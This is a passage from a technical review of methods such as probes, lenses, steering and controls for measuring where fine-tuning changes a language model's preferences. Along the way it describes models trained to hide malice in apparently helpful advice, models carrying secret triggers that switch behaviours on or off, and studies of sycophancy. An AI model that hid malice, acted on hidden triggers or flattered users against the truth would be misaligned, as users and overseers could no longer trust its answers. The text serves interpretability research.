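Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers ran a choice with the two tasks in the opposite order, copied the vector at the end-of-turn token and pasted it into the original run. Up to layer 24, this almost never changed the answer. At layers 28 to 34 it changed the answer more than half the time, and from layer 35 the effect almost disappeared. Yet a probe can read the preference at that token as late as layer 59. At layer 45, the probe may be reading only a record of a choice the model has already made. If an edited Gemma worked the same way, an old preference readable only that late would reveal little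 about how the model chose.

The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering barely worked in Qwen. At layer 38 of 48, where the probe's correlation reached 0.946, steering moved choices by only 6 percentage points in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Steering along the probe's direction changes Gemma's choices, but Gemma can choose without that direction. Removing it from every token left 98–99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23. The researchers suggest that the computation is spread across many other directions.

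### What the original model's probe finds after an edit

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on layer 16 of the original model and applies it, unchanged, to layer 16 of the edited one. Under late overwrite, the middle layers still compute the original preference, so the probe should still predict the old utilities about as accurately as before. If training changed how the middle layers weigh outcomes, the probe might predict the new utilities. It might predict neither if training moved the preference to another direction or removed it from that layer.

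Gilg and colleagues ran this kind of test on variants of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained with LoRA to be, for example, sarcastic or loving. One variant, called misalignment, had learned to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. They fitted utilities to each model's choices among 1,000 tasks, trained probes on the original model at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and applied them to the variants' activations. As a baseline, they measured how well the original model's utilities predicted each variant's.

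The probe outperformed that baseline in all eleven comparisons, with the largest gain on the misalignment variant. That variant's utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's utilities and 0.25 with the probe's predictions. A probe that returned exactly the old utilities would have scored −0.14, so the actual probe's readings had shifted towards the new preferences. This is evidence against the purest form of late overwrite, at least at the layer that produced the score.

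The evidence is limited, because 0.25 is a weak correlation and leaves most of the probe's readings unexplained. They could still resemble the old utilities closely. When two sets of utilities correlate at $a$, and predictions correlate with the second set at $b$, the predictions' correlation with the first set can be as high as

$$ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With $a=-0.14$ and $b=0.25$, the limit is 0.92. Without the correlation with the old utilities, nobody can tell whether the probe's output mostly matched the new preferences or the old ones with a small change.

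For each character, the researchers also picked the layer where the probe best predicted that character's utilities. This raises the score somewhat by chance, and it can hide the late overwrite that the hypothesis predicts. If a probe returned the old utilities at layers 8 to 20 and the new ones at layer 24, only the layer 24 score would be reported as the best. They also tried every character at layer 16, but comparing depths requires the scores from all five layers.

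A probe that still predicts the old utilities does not establish late overwrite either. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play characters such as a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel man named Damien Kross. They trained a probe on one character's utilities and applied it while Gemma played another. Over 30 such pairs, the predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the utilities of the training character and at 0.43 with those of the character Gemma was playing.

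That experiment involved no weight edits, so an edit can't have hidden the first character's preferences. The most likely reason for the result is that the probe had partly learned what each task was about, and the tasks stayed the same. A middle-layer probe could return the old utilities after an edit for the same reason. Training the probe on several characters' preferences reduces the problem. With 2,000 tasks in total, the average correlation on a character absent from training rose from 0.49 with one training character to 0.71 with four.

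The most drastic edit tested was fine-tuning Qwen on 1,485 examples to produce a sadist, which chose the harmful task in 78% of comparisons. At layer 38, the original model's probe gave predictions that correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist gave predictions that correlated at 0.05 with the original model's. On their own models, the original's probe reached 0.94 and the sadist's reached 0.71.

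This near-zero transfer does not show that the edit replaced the old preferences. The −0.10 measures how well the old probe's readings match the *new* utilities, and late overwrite also predicts a poor match there. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the old probe's readings of the edited model with the original utilities. The result also combines the effects of the prompt and the edit, because the sadist's prompts told it to be a sadist and the original model's did not. The sadist's own probe is more informative because it could decode the new preferences at layer 38. If the model reversed the old ones, it had therefore at least begun to do so before the last ten layers.

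### Keeping the old probe or training a new one

When a probe trained on the original model stops working on the edited one, the preference may have disappeared or the probe may no longer fit the network. Training a second probe on the edited model helps distinguish the two. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on code, using probes that identified which item a prompt had paired with a given name. The unchanged probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while the accuracy of a probe retrained at each stage fell only to 79.2%, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. They caution that the difference doesn't divide neatly into information the model moved and information it lost.

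In other cases, a probe trained on the original model still works after the model has changed a lot. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate harmful from harmless requests. He then applied them unchanged to two models developed from each: an instruction-tuned version and one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction separating the two kinds of request had rotated by 17° to 35°. Even so, the probability that a probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one shifted only slightly, by −0.011 to +0.027.

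If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the distance between the two classes. For the models trained on written reasoning, this predicts 82–86%, but the probes kept 88–98%. In those models, 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety had rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

Training a model doesn't change whether a request to kill a person is harmful, but editing its preferences changes what a preference probe is meant to predict. Tsatsos's result is therefore most useful as a control. A researcher could take a preference probe trained on the original model and apply it alongside another probe from that model for something the edit shouldn't change, such as the topic of each option. If the topic probe still works and the preference probe doesn't, a general change in how the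 network represents text is less likely to explain the preference probe's failure.

The two kinds of probe answer different questions, and each can be tested against either set of utilities.

| | Tested against the old utilities | Tested against the new utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's probe, unchanged | Does the old direction still carry the old ranking? | Does the old direction now carry the new ranking? |
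| Probe retrained on the edited model | Can any linear rule still recover the old ranking? | From what depth can a linear rule recover the new ranking? |

Retraining a probe on the old utilities can mislead. Suppose an edit multiplies every utility by −1. Any probe that predicts the new utilities will then predict the old ones if its weights change sign, and training finds that sign automatically. The old preference would seem recoverable at every layer, even in a model that computed only the new one. An unchanged probe's weights keep their sign, so it is more informative in this case. Real edits reverse only some answers, but the problem remains wherever the old ranking can be worked out from the new one and the text.

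Ravulapalli and Chadha describe a hypothetical model that always gives the first of two answers, but whose logit for the second is higher when the second is correct than when it is wrong. A probe on the final vector could identify the correct answer to every question the model got wrong, but the logits alone would also reveal it. The researchers detected no advantage for the final vector over the logits on the mistakes of a fully pretrained Pythia-1.4B. An old preference that seems hidden inside an edited model may be visible in the margins between its final logits, so those are worth checking first. For example, the edited model might choose a rival policy over the carbon tax, but by a narrower margin than it chooses rivals over policies the original model disliked.

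Choosing layers in advance avoids some of the problems with picking the best one afterwards. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of beliefs in fine-tuned models, trained probes on the unmodified model at layers at least 40% of the way through. It kept only the probes that passed a fixed accuracy threshold, checked that they generalised within that model, and then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned models' answers therefore could not influence the choice of layers.

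### Six methods of preference training

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, retrained their probes after each edit. They edited three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with six methods, using LoRA on the attention layers. PPO and GRPO use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn from pairs of answers, but SimPO and ORPO don't need a reference model. KTO learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable.

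The probes were tested on distinguishing the better-rated of two answers from the worse-rated one, using ratings from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model's judgements stand in for human preferences. These ratings are not a measure of which answer the probed model would choose. A probe could separate good answers from bad ones perfectly at some layer of a model that always chooses the bad one, so these results cannot directly show whether an edit preserved or replaced a model's preferences.

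A classifier was trained on 10,000 pairs of answers, using the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected one's. This classifier is more like a utility probe than it seems because, as *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) points out, a linear score of the difference between two vectors equals the difference between their separate scores.

The results give the best layer's accuracy on held-out pairs, with the layer number in brackets.

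| | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6% (19) | 84.4% (11) | 89.0% (24) |
| PPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.7% (11) | 89.0% (22) |
| SimPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.6% (11) | 89.1% (24) |
| DPO | 76.7% (18) | 80.3% (13) | 84.7% (20) |
| ORPO | 76.9% (18) | 78.6% (25) | 85.4% (22) |
| GRPO | 81.8% (19) | 94.6% (13) | 94.8% (20) |
| KTO | 92.2% (22) | 95.8% (24) | 97.0% (25) |

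PPO and SimPO left accuracy almost unchanged. GRPO and KTO raised it in every model, while DPO and ORPO lowered it in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

The layer numbers may not show where each method moved the preference. In Llama, the best layer went from 11 to 24 after KTO and to 25 after ORPO. Sinha and colleagues found that separability tended to have two peaks, one in the early-middle layers and one in the middle-late layers. If the peaks are nearly equal, a small change in either can move the maximum from one to the other. Accuracy also went in opposite directions after KTO and ORPO, so the similar layer numbers do not indicate a similar change.

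ORPO also badly damaged Llama, lowering its average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, from 6.33 to 2.12. That general damage may explain the weaker separation between good and bad answers. KTO raised probe accuracy by more than 11 percentage points but barely changed the MT-Bench score, which went from 6.33 to 6.31. Training can evidently change how well a layer separates good answers from bad ones without much changing the quality of the model's own answers.

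Some of KTO's gain might come from the data. Sinha and colleagues drew the probe's pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that matched each training method, and only KTO used its version. Probe accuracy can vary greatly between datasets and models. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, a linear probe on a different model picked the human-preferred reply only about 61% of the time. Testing every model on the same pairs, with both the original probe and a retrained one, would show how much of the change came from the training.

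## How is the layer where the two models diverge measured?

Lenses and probes produce a reading at each layer of a model, and these readings form a curve. To find where an edit takes effect, researchers subtract the edited model's curve from the original's and use a rule to pick one layer, called the divergence layer. Applying a different rule to the same two curves can give a different layer, and so can using a different lens.

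### The comparison, step by step

These steps use margins, but they work the same way for probe scores.

1. Give both models exactly the same prompts, including any system prompt. Use the preference questions themselves, because an edit may leave little trace on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, one model had learned to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. Comparing its output scores on ordinary text with the original model's put a whale-related word in first place. For a version that had also learned to avoid those words when the trigger was absent, the best-placed one came 8,582nd.
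2. Ask every question in both option orders.
3. Read both models at the token just before the letter. If the reply has to start with fixed words, such as "The best answer is", add them to the prompt so that the letter comes next.
4. Decode the margin at every layer of both models and average it over the two orders. At the last layer, check that each model's own readout matches its real output.
5. At each layer, subtract the edited model's margin from the original's. The result is the gap, $g_\ell = m_\ell^{\text{orig}} - m_\ell^{\text{edit}}$. If the original ends at 3 and the edited model at −3, the final gap is 6.
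6. Apply a rule, chosen in advance, that turns these curves into a divergence layer.
7. Resample the questions to estimate how uncertain that layer is.
8. Repeat the whole measurement on control models and control questions.

The main analysis should cover only questions where the edited model reversed its answer in both orders, because averaging over the orders can make a bias towards one letter look like a reversed preference. Suppose the edited model's margin for the carbon tax is −3 when the tax is option A and +1 when it is option B. The average is −1, which looks like a reversed preference, but the model answered "B" both times. Half the difference between the margins, (−3 − 1)/2 = −2, measures the bias towards the letter A, and a negative value means a bias towards B. Researchers can calculate this at every layer of both models to see whether the edit introduced a letter bias.

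### What the rules give on the same curves

The margins below are invented examples for an original eight-layer model and two edited versions of it. Both edited models end at a margin of −3, but one turns late and the other early.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Late-turning margin | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
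| Late-turning gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Early-turning margin | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.3 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| Early-turning gap | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The half-gap rule picks the first layer where the gap reaches half its final value. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used it to find where correct and incorrect examples in a prompt start to affect accuracy differently. Here, half the final gap is 3. The late-turning model reaches it at layer 7, where its gap is 3.7, and the early-turning model reaches it at layer 5, where its gap is 3.8.

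Under the sign rule, the two models diverge at the layer where the edited model's margin switches to the side of its final answer and stays there. That is layer 7 for the late-turning model and layer 3 for the early-turning one. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) uses a similar measure called commit depth, which is the last layer whose sign disagrees with the output. It would give layers 6 and 2 on these curves. The "prediction depth" of Belrose and colleagues applies the same idea to the whole vocabulary by counting the layers a model needs before its top token stops changing.

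KL divergence measures how much the two models' decoded probabilities differ at each layer. The simplest calculation for the example uses only the probabilities of the letters A and B.

| Rule | Late-turning model | Early-turning model |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the final gap | 7 | 5 |
| First lasting change of sign | 7 | 3 |
| Half of the final KL divergence, weighted by the original model's probabilities | 8 | 5 |
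| Half of the final KL divergence, weighted by the edited model's probabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Largest KL divergence | 8 | 8 |

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the result can shift by a layer depending on which model's probabilities are used as weights. Its peak doesn't help locate the divergence, because it falls at the output either way. Over the full vocabulary, KL divergence also picks up changes unrelated to the choice between A and B. If A and B together have only 0.1% of the probability at a middle layer, the preference between them could reverse completely and barely affect the total, while a new formatting habit could raise it a lot.

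The half-gap rule depends on the size of the edited model's final margin. If the early-turning model's last layer pushed its margin to −9 instead of −3, the final gap would be 12 and the rule would pick layer 8, although nothing before the last layer had changed. The sign rule would still pick layer 3, but it is less reliable when margins are near zero. If a model's margin hovered around zero, a small reading error at layer 6 would move the start of the "lasting" change to layer 7.

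The size of the residual stream also affects the gap. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) show in *Surrogate Fidelity* that changing a vector alters a two-option margin directly, along the difference between the options' unembedding directions, and indirectly, by changing the scale that normalisation divides by. Suppose both models have 6 units along that direction at some layer, but the scale is 2 in the original and 3 in the edited model. Their margins are then 3 and 2, and the gap of 1 comes entirely from the scale. The scale is always positive, so it can't change the sign of either model's margin. The indirect effect was small when they removed parts of the input, but an edit might change the scale more.

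### What the two patterns suggest

The late-turning model matches the original for four layers, still favours the old answer at layer 6 and reverses at layer 7. A late overwrite would produce a curve like this. The early-turning model favours the new answer from layer 3 on, and its margin for the old answer never rises above 0.1. This suggests the edit changed how the model weighs or represents the two outcomes well before the output.

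A divergence layer shows where a difference becomes visible, but the cause may lie earlier. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), a model answered a question correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. The logit lens showed similar uncertainty in both until layer 25 of 32, where the first token of the correct answer reached 22.2% probability in one format and 0.3% in the other. Yet the researchers repaired the error by intervening on attention heads at layer 10. The change behind either curve in the example could also begin several layers before it appears in the margin.

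### Why the rule comes first

For the early-turning model, the KL peak gives layer 8 and the sign rule gives layer 3, although both describe the same curve. A researcher who expected late overwrite could therefore choose the KL peak, and one who expected a deeper change could choose the sign rule.

Real measurements can also disagree about the layer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal readings on exam questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19. The paper describes the KL divergence between the two conditions as peaking around layer 23, but its experiment on the layer with the largest KL divergence uses layer 32. If this were an edited model, layer 19 would suggest a change in the middle of the network and layer 32 a change at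 the output.

Their score for each answer rescales the logits so that the lowest of the four options gets 0 and the highest gets 1. On a preference question with only two options, one would always get 0 and the other 1, so the score would show which option leads but not by how much.

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, shows a good way to choose a layer beforehand. Rana asked four language models factual questions and measured how accurately the residual stream at each layer could be used to identify the answer the model went on to give. The "onset layer" was the first layer where this accuracy was at least halfway from chance to its peak. Rana chose the layer using questions about half of the subjects (people, towns, films and companies) and reported results for the other half. Splitting by subject mattered because several questions about the same subject were nearly identical. For preferences,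 this means keeping all questions about a topic, such as the carbon tax, in the same half.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, but Rana notes that trained classifiers show no such jump. So when the divergence appears sharp at one layer, this may be partly due to the measure, and a different measure may show a gradual change.

Before looking at the test questions, researchers should write down the rule, the lens, the smallest final gap they will analyse and what they will count as "late". If "late" means the last quarter of the network, it covers layers 7 and 8 in the example. The half-gap and sign rules both put the late-turning model inside this range and the early-turning model outside it. It makes sense to choose one rule for the main result and report the other beside it, since a conclusion that changes with the rule is weak.

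### Uncertainty over prompts

Chlenski and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from 1,000 resamples of the prompts, and the same method works for a divergence layer. With 500 questions, each round draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, then recalculates the average curves and applies the rule to get a layer. The interval is the middle 95% of the layers from 1,000 rounds. Each draw has to keep a question's two orders and both models' readings together. If the carbon tax appears in 40 of the questions, those 40 are not independent, so resampling whole groups of related questions is safer.

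This interval describes uncertainty about the average, which may not resemble any single question. Suppose one edit produces the late-turning curve on half the questions and the early-turning curve on the other half. The average edited margin is then 0.05 at layer 5 and −0.55 at layer 6, so the sign rule picks layer 6, even though half the questions change sign at layer 3 and half at layer 7. With enough questions, the interval around layer 6 could still be narrow. A histogram of the divergence layers for individual questions would show the two groups.

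### Which lens to use on which model

Researchers fit each tuned or Jacobian lens to a specific model, and an edit creates a second model. A tuned lens fitted to the edited model may hide a preference left over from the original, because the lens learns to predict the edited model's answer.

Deng found evidence of this problem in models without such an edit. On questions where a small change of wording reverses the right answer, the middle layers often favoured the wrong answer before later layers corrected it. This error looked smaller through a tuned lens trained on the same kind of question, but reappeared with a lens trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned the correction, which in an edited model would mean learning the edit.

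The original model's lens has not been exposed to the new answers, which makes it attractive for finding an old preference. But the edit may have rotated the representations that the lens expects, as further training did in Tsatsos's models. A tuned lens fitted to the original has also learned to predict the old answers, so it may still show them for an edited model that no longer favours them.

A tuned lens fitted to one model can work well on a related model. Belrose and colleagues fitted a lens to LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model trained from LLaMA, keeping the lens's maps but using Vicuna's unembedding. On general text, the transferred lens's predictions were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens fitted to Vicuna. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the two lenses did not differ significantly. However, a lens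 that matches the final output on ordinary conversation may still misread a preference in the middle layers.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* decodes both models with the original model's lenses and unembedding. Differences in the readout therefore can't come from a change in the unembedding, and a lens fitted once can be reused for any number of edited versions.

A Jacobian lens measures something different depending on which model it comes from, because it summarises what all of that model's later layers do with a vector. Applied to the edited model's middle layers, the original's lens shows the effect they would tend to have on the original's output, while the edited model's lens shows the effect they tend to have on its own output. Suppose the edited model's late layers reverse every leaning. A middle-layer leaning of +2 towards the old answer then gives +2 through the original's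 lens and −2 through the edited model's lens, which would correctly describe the reversal but hide the old preference. In practice, a lens averaged over ordinary text might miss a reversal that only happens on forced choices, and then both lenses would give +2.

The best approach is to read each model with both models' lenses, which gives four curves. Reading the original model with the edited model's lens serves as a check. The original model's preferences are already known, so if this reading shows the new answer, which the original model never learned, the answer probably comes from the lens.

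| Reading of the edited model's middle layers | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both lenses show the old answer | The old leaning is probably still there, since the edited model's lens had every reason to show the new one |
| Both lenses show the new answer | The change has probably happened by this layer, since the original's lens never learned the new answer |
| The original's lens shows the old answer and the edited model's lens the new one | Late overwrite is possible, but so is a lens that anticipates the answer, so the layer needs another test |
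| The original's lens shows the new answer and the edited model's lens the old one | Rotation or a poorly fitted lens is likely, and neither curve is safe to use |

Agreement between tuned lenses fitted to the two models is informative because the lenses tend to err in opposite directions. It is not proof, because both lenses could respond to something the model doesn't use for its choice.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison of readouts from two stages of training in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. In each of three model families, they found a direction for sycophancy in the final model and used it to score the training data, then repeated the analysis with a direction from the base model. The conclusions were the same, which made it less likely that they depended on which model supplied the direction.

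The logit lens has no fitted parameters. If training left the unembedding frozen, as in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, the original and edited models share the same logit lens. Any error that affects both models equally cancels out in the gap between their curves, but the individual curves can still be badly wrong. In Deng's study, the average wrong leaning for Llama-3-8B was 0.72 when measured with the logit lens. It was 0.023 when Deng instead copied the middle-layer vectors into a neutral prompt and observed which answer they favoured.

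### Controls

Any training changes a network, so a gap in the middle layers may not come from the new preferences. The first control is a copy of the original model trained on unrelated data, such as general instructions, with the same method, number of steps and learning rate. If the control's margins also differ from the original's by 0.8 at layer 12, a gap of 1 there in the preference-edited model is weak evidence that the new preferences caused it.

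A stricter version uses the same prompts as the real edit but trains the model to keep its old answers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* applied this control to a model that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret word. When the researchers decoded the changes in the weights, words of refusal ranked highly. But in the version trained with LoRA, those words ranked just as highly in a control model trained to refuse even when the prompt contained the secret word. The ranking therefore showed that training involved refusals, not that the secret word switched them off. Decoding a model edited on thousands of policy questions could produce the same kind of false alarm.

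Shuffling the preference labels tests whether the result depends on the preferences at all. One method trains another edited model on the same questions, with the preferred outcomes assigned at random. This model learns the format and is trained on the same policies, but has no consistent ranking to learn. Another method, which takes less compute, keeps the existing models and randomly swaps which outcome counts as the originally preferred one. This reverses the sign of the gap on about half the questions, so the average gap should fall to around zero. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large a gap chance alone produces at each layer. Rana's version gave each question the answer to another question of the same kind, which reduced decoding accuracy to 6–8%.

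The check for letter bias should do more than test both orders of the options, because scoring only the letters can hide a leaning. Deng wrote 96 pairs of everyday scenarios and scored either the letters A and B or the full wording of the options. In two models, the wrong leanings in the middle layers were about five times as large when measured with the full wording (1.15 compared with 0.19 in one model, and 0.98 compared with 0.22 in the other). So if an edited model shows no old preference in the letters, it is worth scoring "introduce a carbon tax" and the rival policy directly. Long phrases get lower probabilities than short ones, so the comparison should use the difference between prompts or models, which cancels out any constant effect of length.

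Preferences that the edit did not target show how specific the change is. After an edit to climate policy, a researcher might ask both models to choose between sums of money or between kinds of task. If the two models' margins on these choices match at every layer while their climate margins separate at layer 5, general drift is an unlikely explanation. If the untargeted margins also separate at layer 5 but match again by the output, the middle layers have changed in a way that the lens decodes incorrectly or that later layers undo, and the climate result becomes hard to interpret.

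The procedure also needs testing on a case with a known answer, such as a model trained only in its last few layers. Its earlier layers are identical to the original's, so the two models can't diverge before the trained layers.

### When the answer follows written reasoning

So far, the model has given its answer letter immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning becomes part of its input, so the margin can vary with the position in the text as well as with the layer.

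In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked the models factual questions and questions without a correct answer, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project. Some prompts added that the user or a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The models either answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

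Reasoning usually made the models less sycophantic. When Qwen had originally answered a factual question correctly, it switched to the professor's wrong suggestion 83.9% of the time without reasoning and 20.7% with it. To see how this happened inside the models, Feng and colleagues trained a tuned lens for each one on general text. They subtracted the logit of the sycophantic answer from the logit of the answer the model gave without any suggestion, so a negative value meant the model favoured the suggestion.

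This difference was first measured at every layer before the model had written anything. When the prompt contained a suggestion, the difference at the final layer already favoured it. The instruction to reason step by step weakened that preference before the model wrote any reasoning, especially on factual questions. A comparison between an original model and an edited one therefore has to use the same reasoning instruction for both.

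Next they divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and read all layers at each point. They sorted the samples by whether the final answer was sycophantic with and without reasoning. On factual questions where the user suggested an answer, for example, reasoning turned 332 of Qwen's sycophantic answers into independent ones and 26 independent answers into sycophantic ones. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the model's internal leaning moved from the suggested answer to the independent one, and when reasoning made an answer sycophantic, it moved the other way. The leaning towards the suggestion grew stronger where the model was sycophantic both times, and the leaning stayed stable where the model was independent both times.

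Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed by the prompt. The direction of the shifts is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because sorting samples by their final answers largely determines where each group's curve ends, and the answers without reasoning are a good guide to where it starts. Averaging can also make abrupt changes look gradual, for example when one sample switches after 20% of its reasoning and another after 70%.

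*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) supports the conclusion with probes, which predicted sycophancy with only 55–68% accuracy from the prompt and did 8 to 18 percentage points better later in the reasoning. But a later probe that does no better than predictions from the text alone may only be detecting what the model has already written. The probes did 15.2 points better than text-only predictions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but 8.7 points worse for Falcon-H1R.

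Reading a leaning mid-sentence is also difficult because the next token is an ordinary word, not a letter. One solution is to cut the reasoning at a chosen point, add the fixed words that introduce the answer, and measure the margin there. The result also depends on the lens. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a middle-layer vector into another prompt and has the model describe it. The two methods agreed on whether the model favoured the correct answer at 75.6% of reasoning steps in the middle layers. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes detected the correct answer and the logit lens missed it, so the logit lens curve may stay flat during reasoning even when the model already leans toward an answer.

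Reasoning can also lead to an answer other than the two that the margin compares. After a user's suggestion, Llama switched to a third option 4.2% of the time without reasoning and 30.6% of the time with it. In a choice between two policies, the equivalent would be refusing to choose or arguing that both are equally good. Researchers need to count those replies separately.

The biggest difficulty in comparing the two models is that they write different reasoning before they answer. Given the same question, the original might list the benefits of a carbon tax and the edited model its costs. The text preceding the answer letter then differs between the models, so a gap in the middle layers may only reflect that difference.

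One way to separate the two effects is to run both models on both pieces of reasoning. The margins below are made-up examples for the token just before the letter, at layer 16 of a 32-layer network.

| | Reasoning written by the original model | Reasoning written by the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model reads it | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Edited model reads it | 1.8 | −2.0 |

Most of the gap between the models comes from the reasoning they wrote. The gap is 4 when each model reads its own reasoning, but only 0.2 or 0.5 when both read the same text. With only the first measurement, the edit would seem to have changed how the middle layers respond to the question. The search for the edit should therefore move earlier in the reasoning, to the first token where the two models, given identical text so far, begin to favour different words.

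## Do models form one answer early and overturn it late?

Some models favour one answer in their middle layers and give another at the output, but several experiments that seem to show this actually show something else. Most of the evidence comes from models whose weights stay fixed. Researchers give the same model two versions of a prompt, one of which pushes it towards a different answer, and compare what they can decode at each layer. When pushed this way, the model may form its usual answer and then overturn it, never form that answer, or hold two candidates and settle on one at a later layer.

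### False examples

The idea that a model forms an answer early and overturns it late comes mainly from Halawi and colleagues. They tested 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech, and put up to 40 solved examples before each question. One version of the prompt labelled every example correctly, and the other swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive film review was labelled "negative". One of the models, GPT-J, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 false examples than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, its errors increasingly matched the swapped labels, so the false examples were not just causing random mistakes.

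The logit lens showed similar accuracy in the early layers for prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones. Accuracy then split at what the researchers call a critical layer, rising with correct examples and falling with false ones. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the split came between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. To find the cause, the researchers set the outputs of different components after layer 16 to zero.

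| GPT-J, average accuracy | False examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| No layers after 16 | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| No attention heads after 16 | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| No feed-forward parts after 16 | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing the late attention heads helped as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the feed-forward parts made almost no difference. With false examples, the late layers turned a right answer at layer 16 into a wrong one at the output on about one question in ten (net).

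However, false examples had already lowered GPT-J's score by 16 points at layer 16, more than half of the eventual 28. GPT-J is also the clearest case, since removing the late layers gained less than 3 points in GPT-2 XL and less than 1 in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5. Every model had some earlier layer that scored better than its final output, but choosing the best of many layers makes that result more likely.

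Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copies what came next. A false induction head finds earlier examples of the same class as the new question and copies their false label. To look for such heads, the researchers measured the attention $a_i$ that each head pays to the label of example $i$ while it processes the new question. With $c$ possible labels, a head's score is

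$$\sum_{\text{same class}}a_i-\frac{1}{c-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}}a_i.$$

In a task with three labels, a head that puts 60% of its attention on labels from the same class and a total of 20% on labels from the other two scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that attends equally to all three classes scores zero.

The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, were chosen using only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. Removing them reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. The selected heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with −0.04 for random sets of heads. More than half of the gap remained,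 either because other components contribute or because setting a head to zero disturbs the model in other ways.

For one set of film reviews, the researchers also replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Despite the false examples, the middle layers' answers were more accurate than chance with the original labels, but not with the letters. The early answer therefore depended on what the words already meant to the model, since the letters had no such meaning outside the prompt.

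### A user's wrong opinion

The curves look different when the pressure comes from a user's opinion. In Wang and colleagues' exam-question experiments, seven models agreed with the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. The turning point near layer 19 in Llama-3.1-8B might suggest that the model favors the correct answer until that layer and then switches to the user's.

The readings at the other layers don't support that explanation. Through layer 10, neither answer led, with or without the opinion. Between layers 16 and 19, the model developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, and for the user's answer when it did. With the opinion present, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, so the late layers had little to overturn. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the opinion as preventing the preference for the correct answer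 from emerging, although their title refers to truth being overridden.

They also copied internal vectors between the two kinds of run, which changed how often the models agreed with the user. In Llama, they did this only at layer 32, the last layer. A vector from that layer almost completely determines the output, so copying it could not show where the change began.

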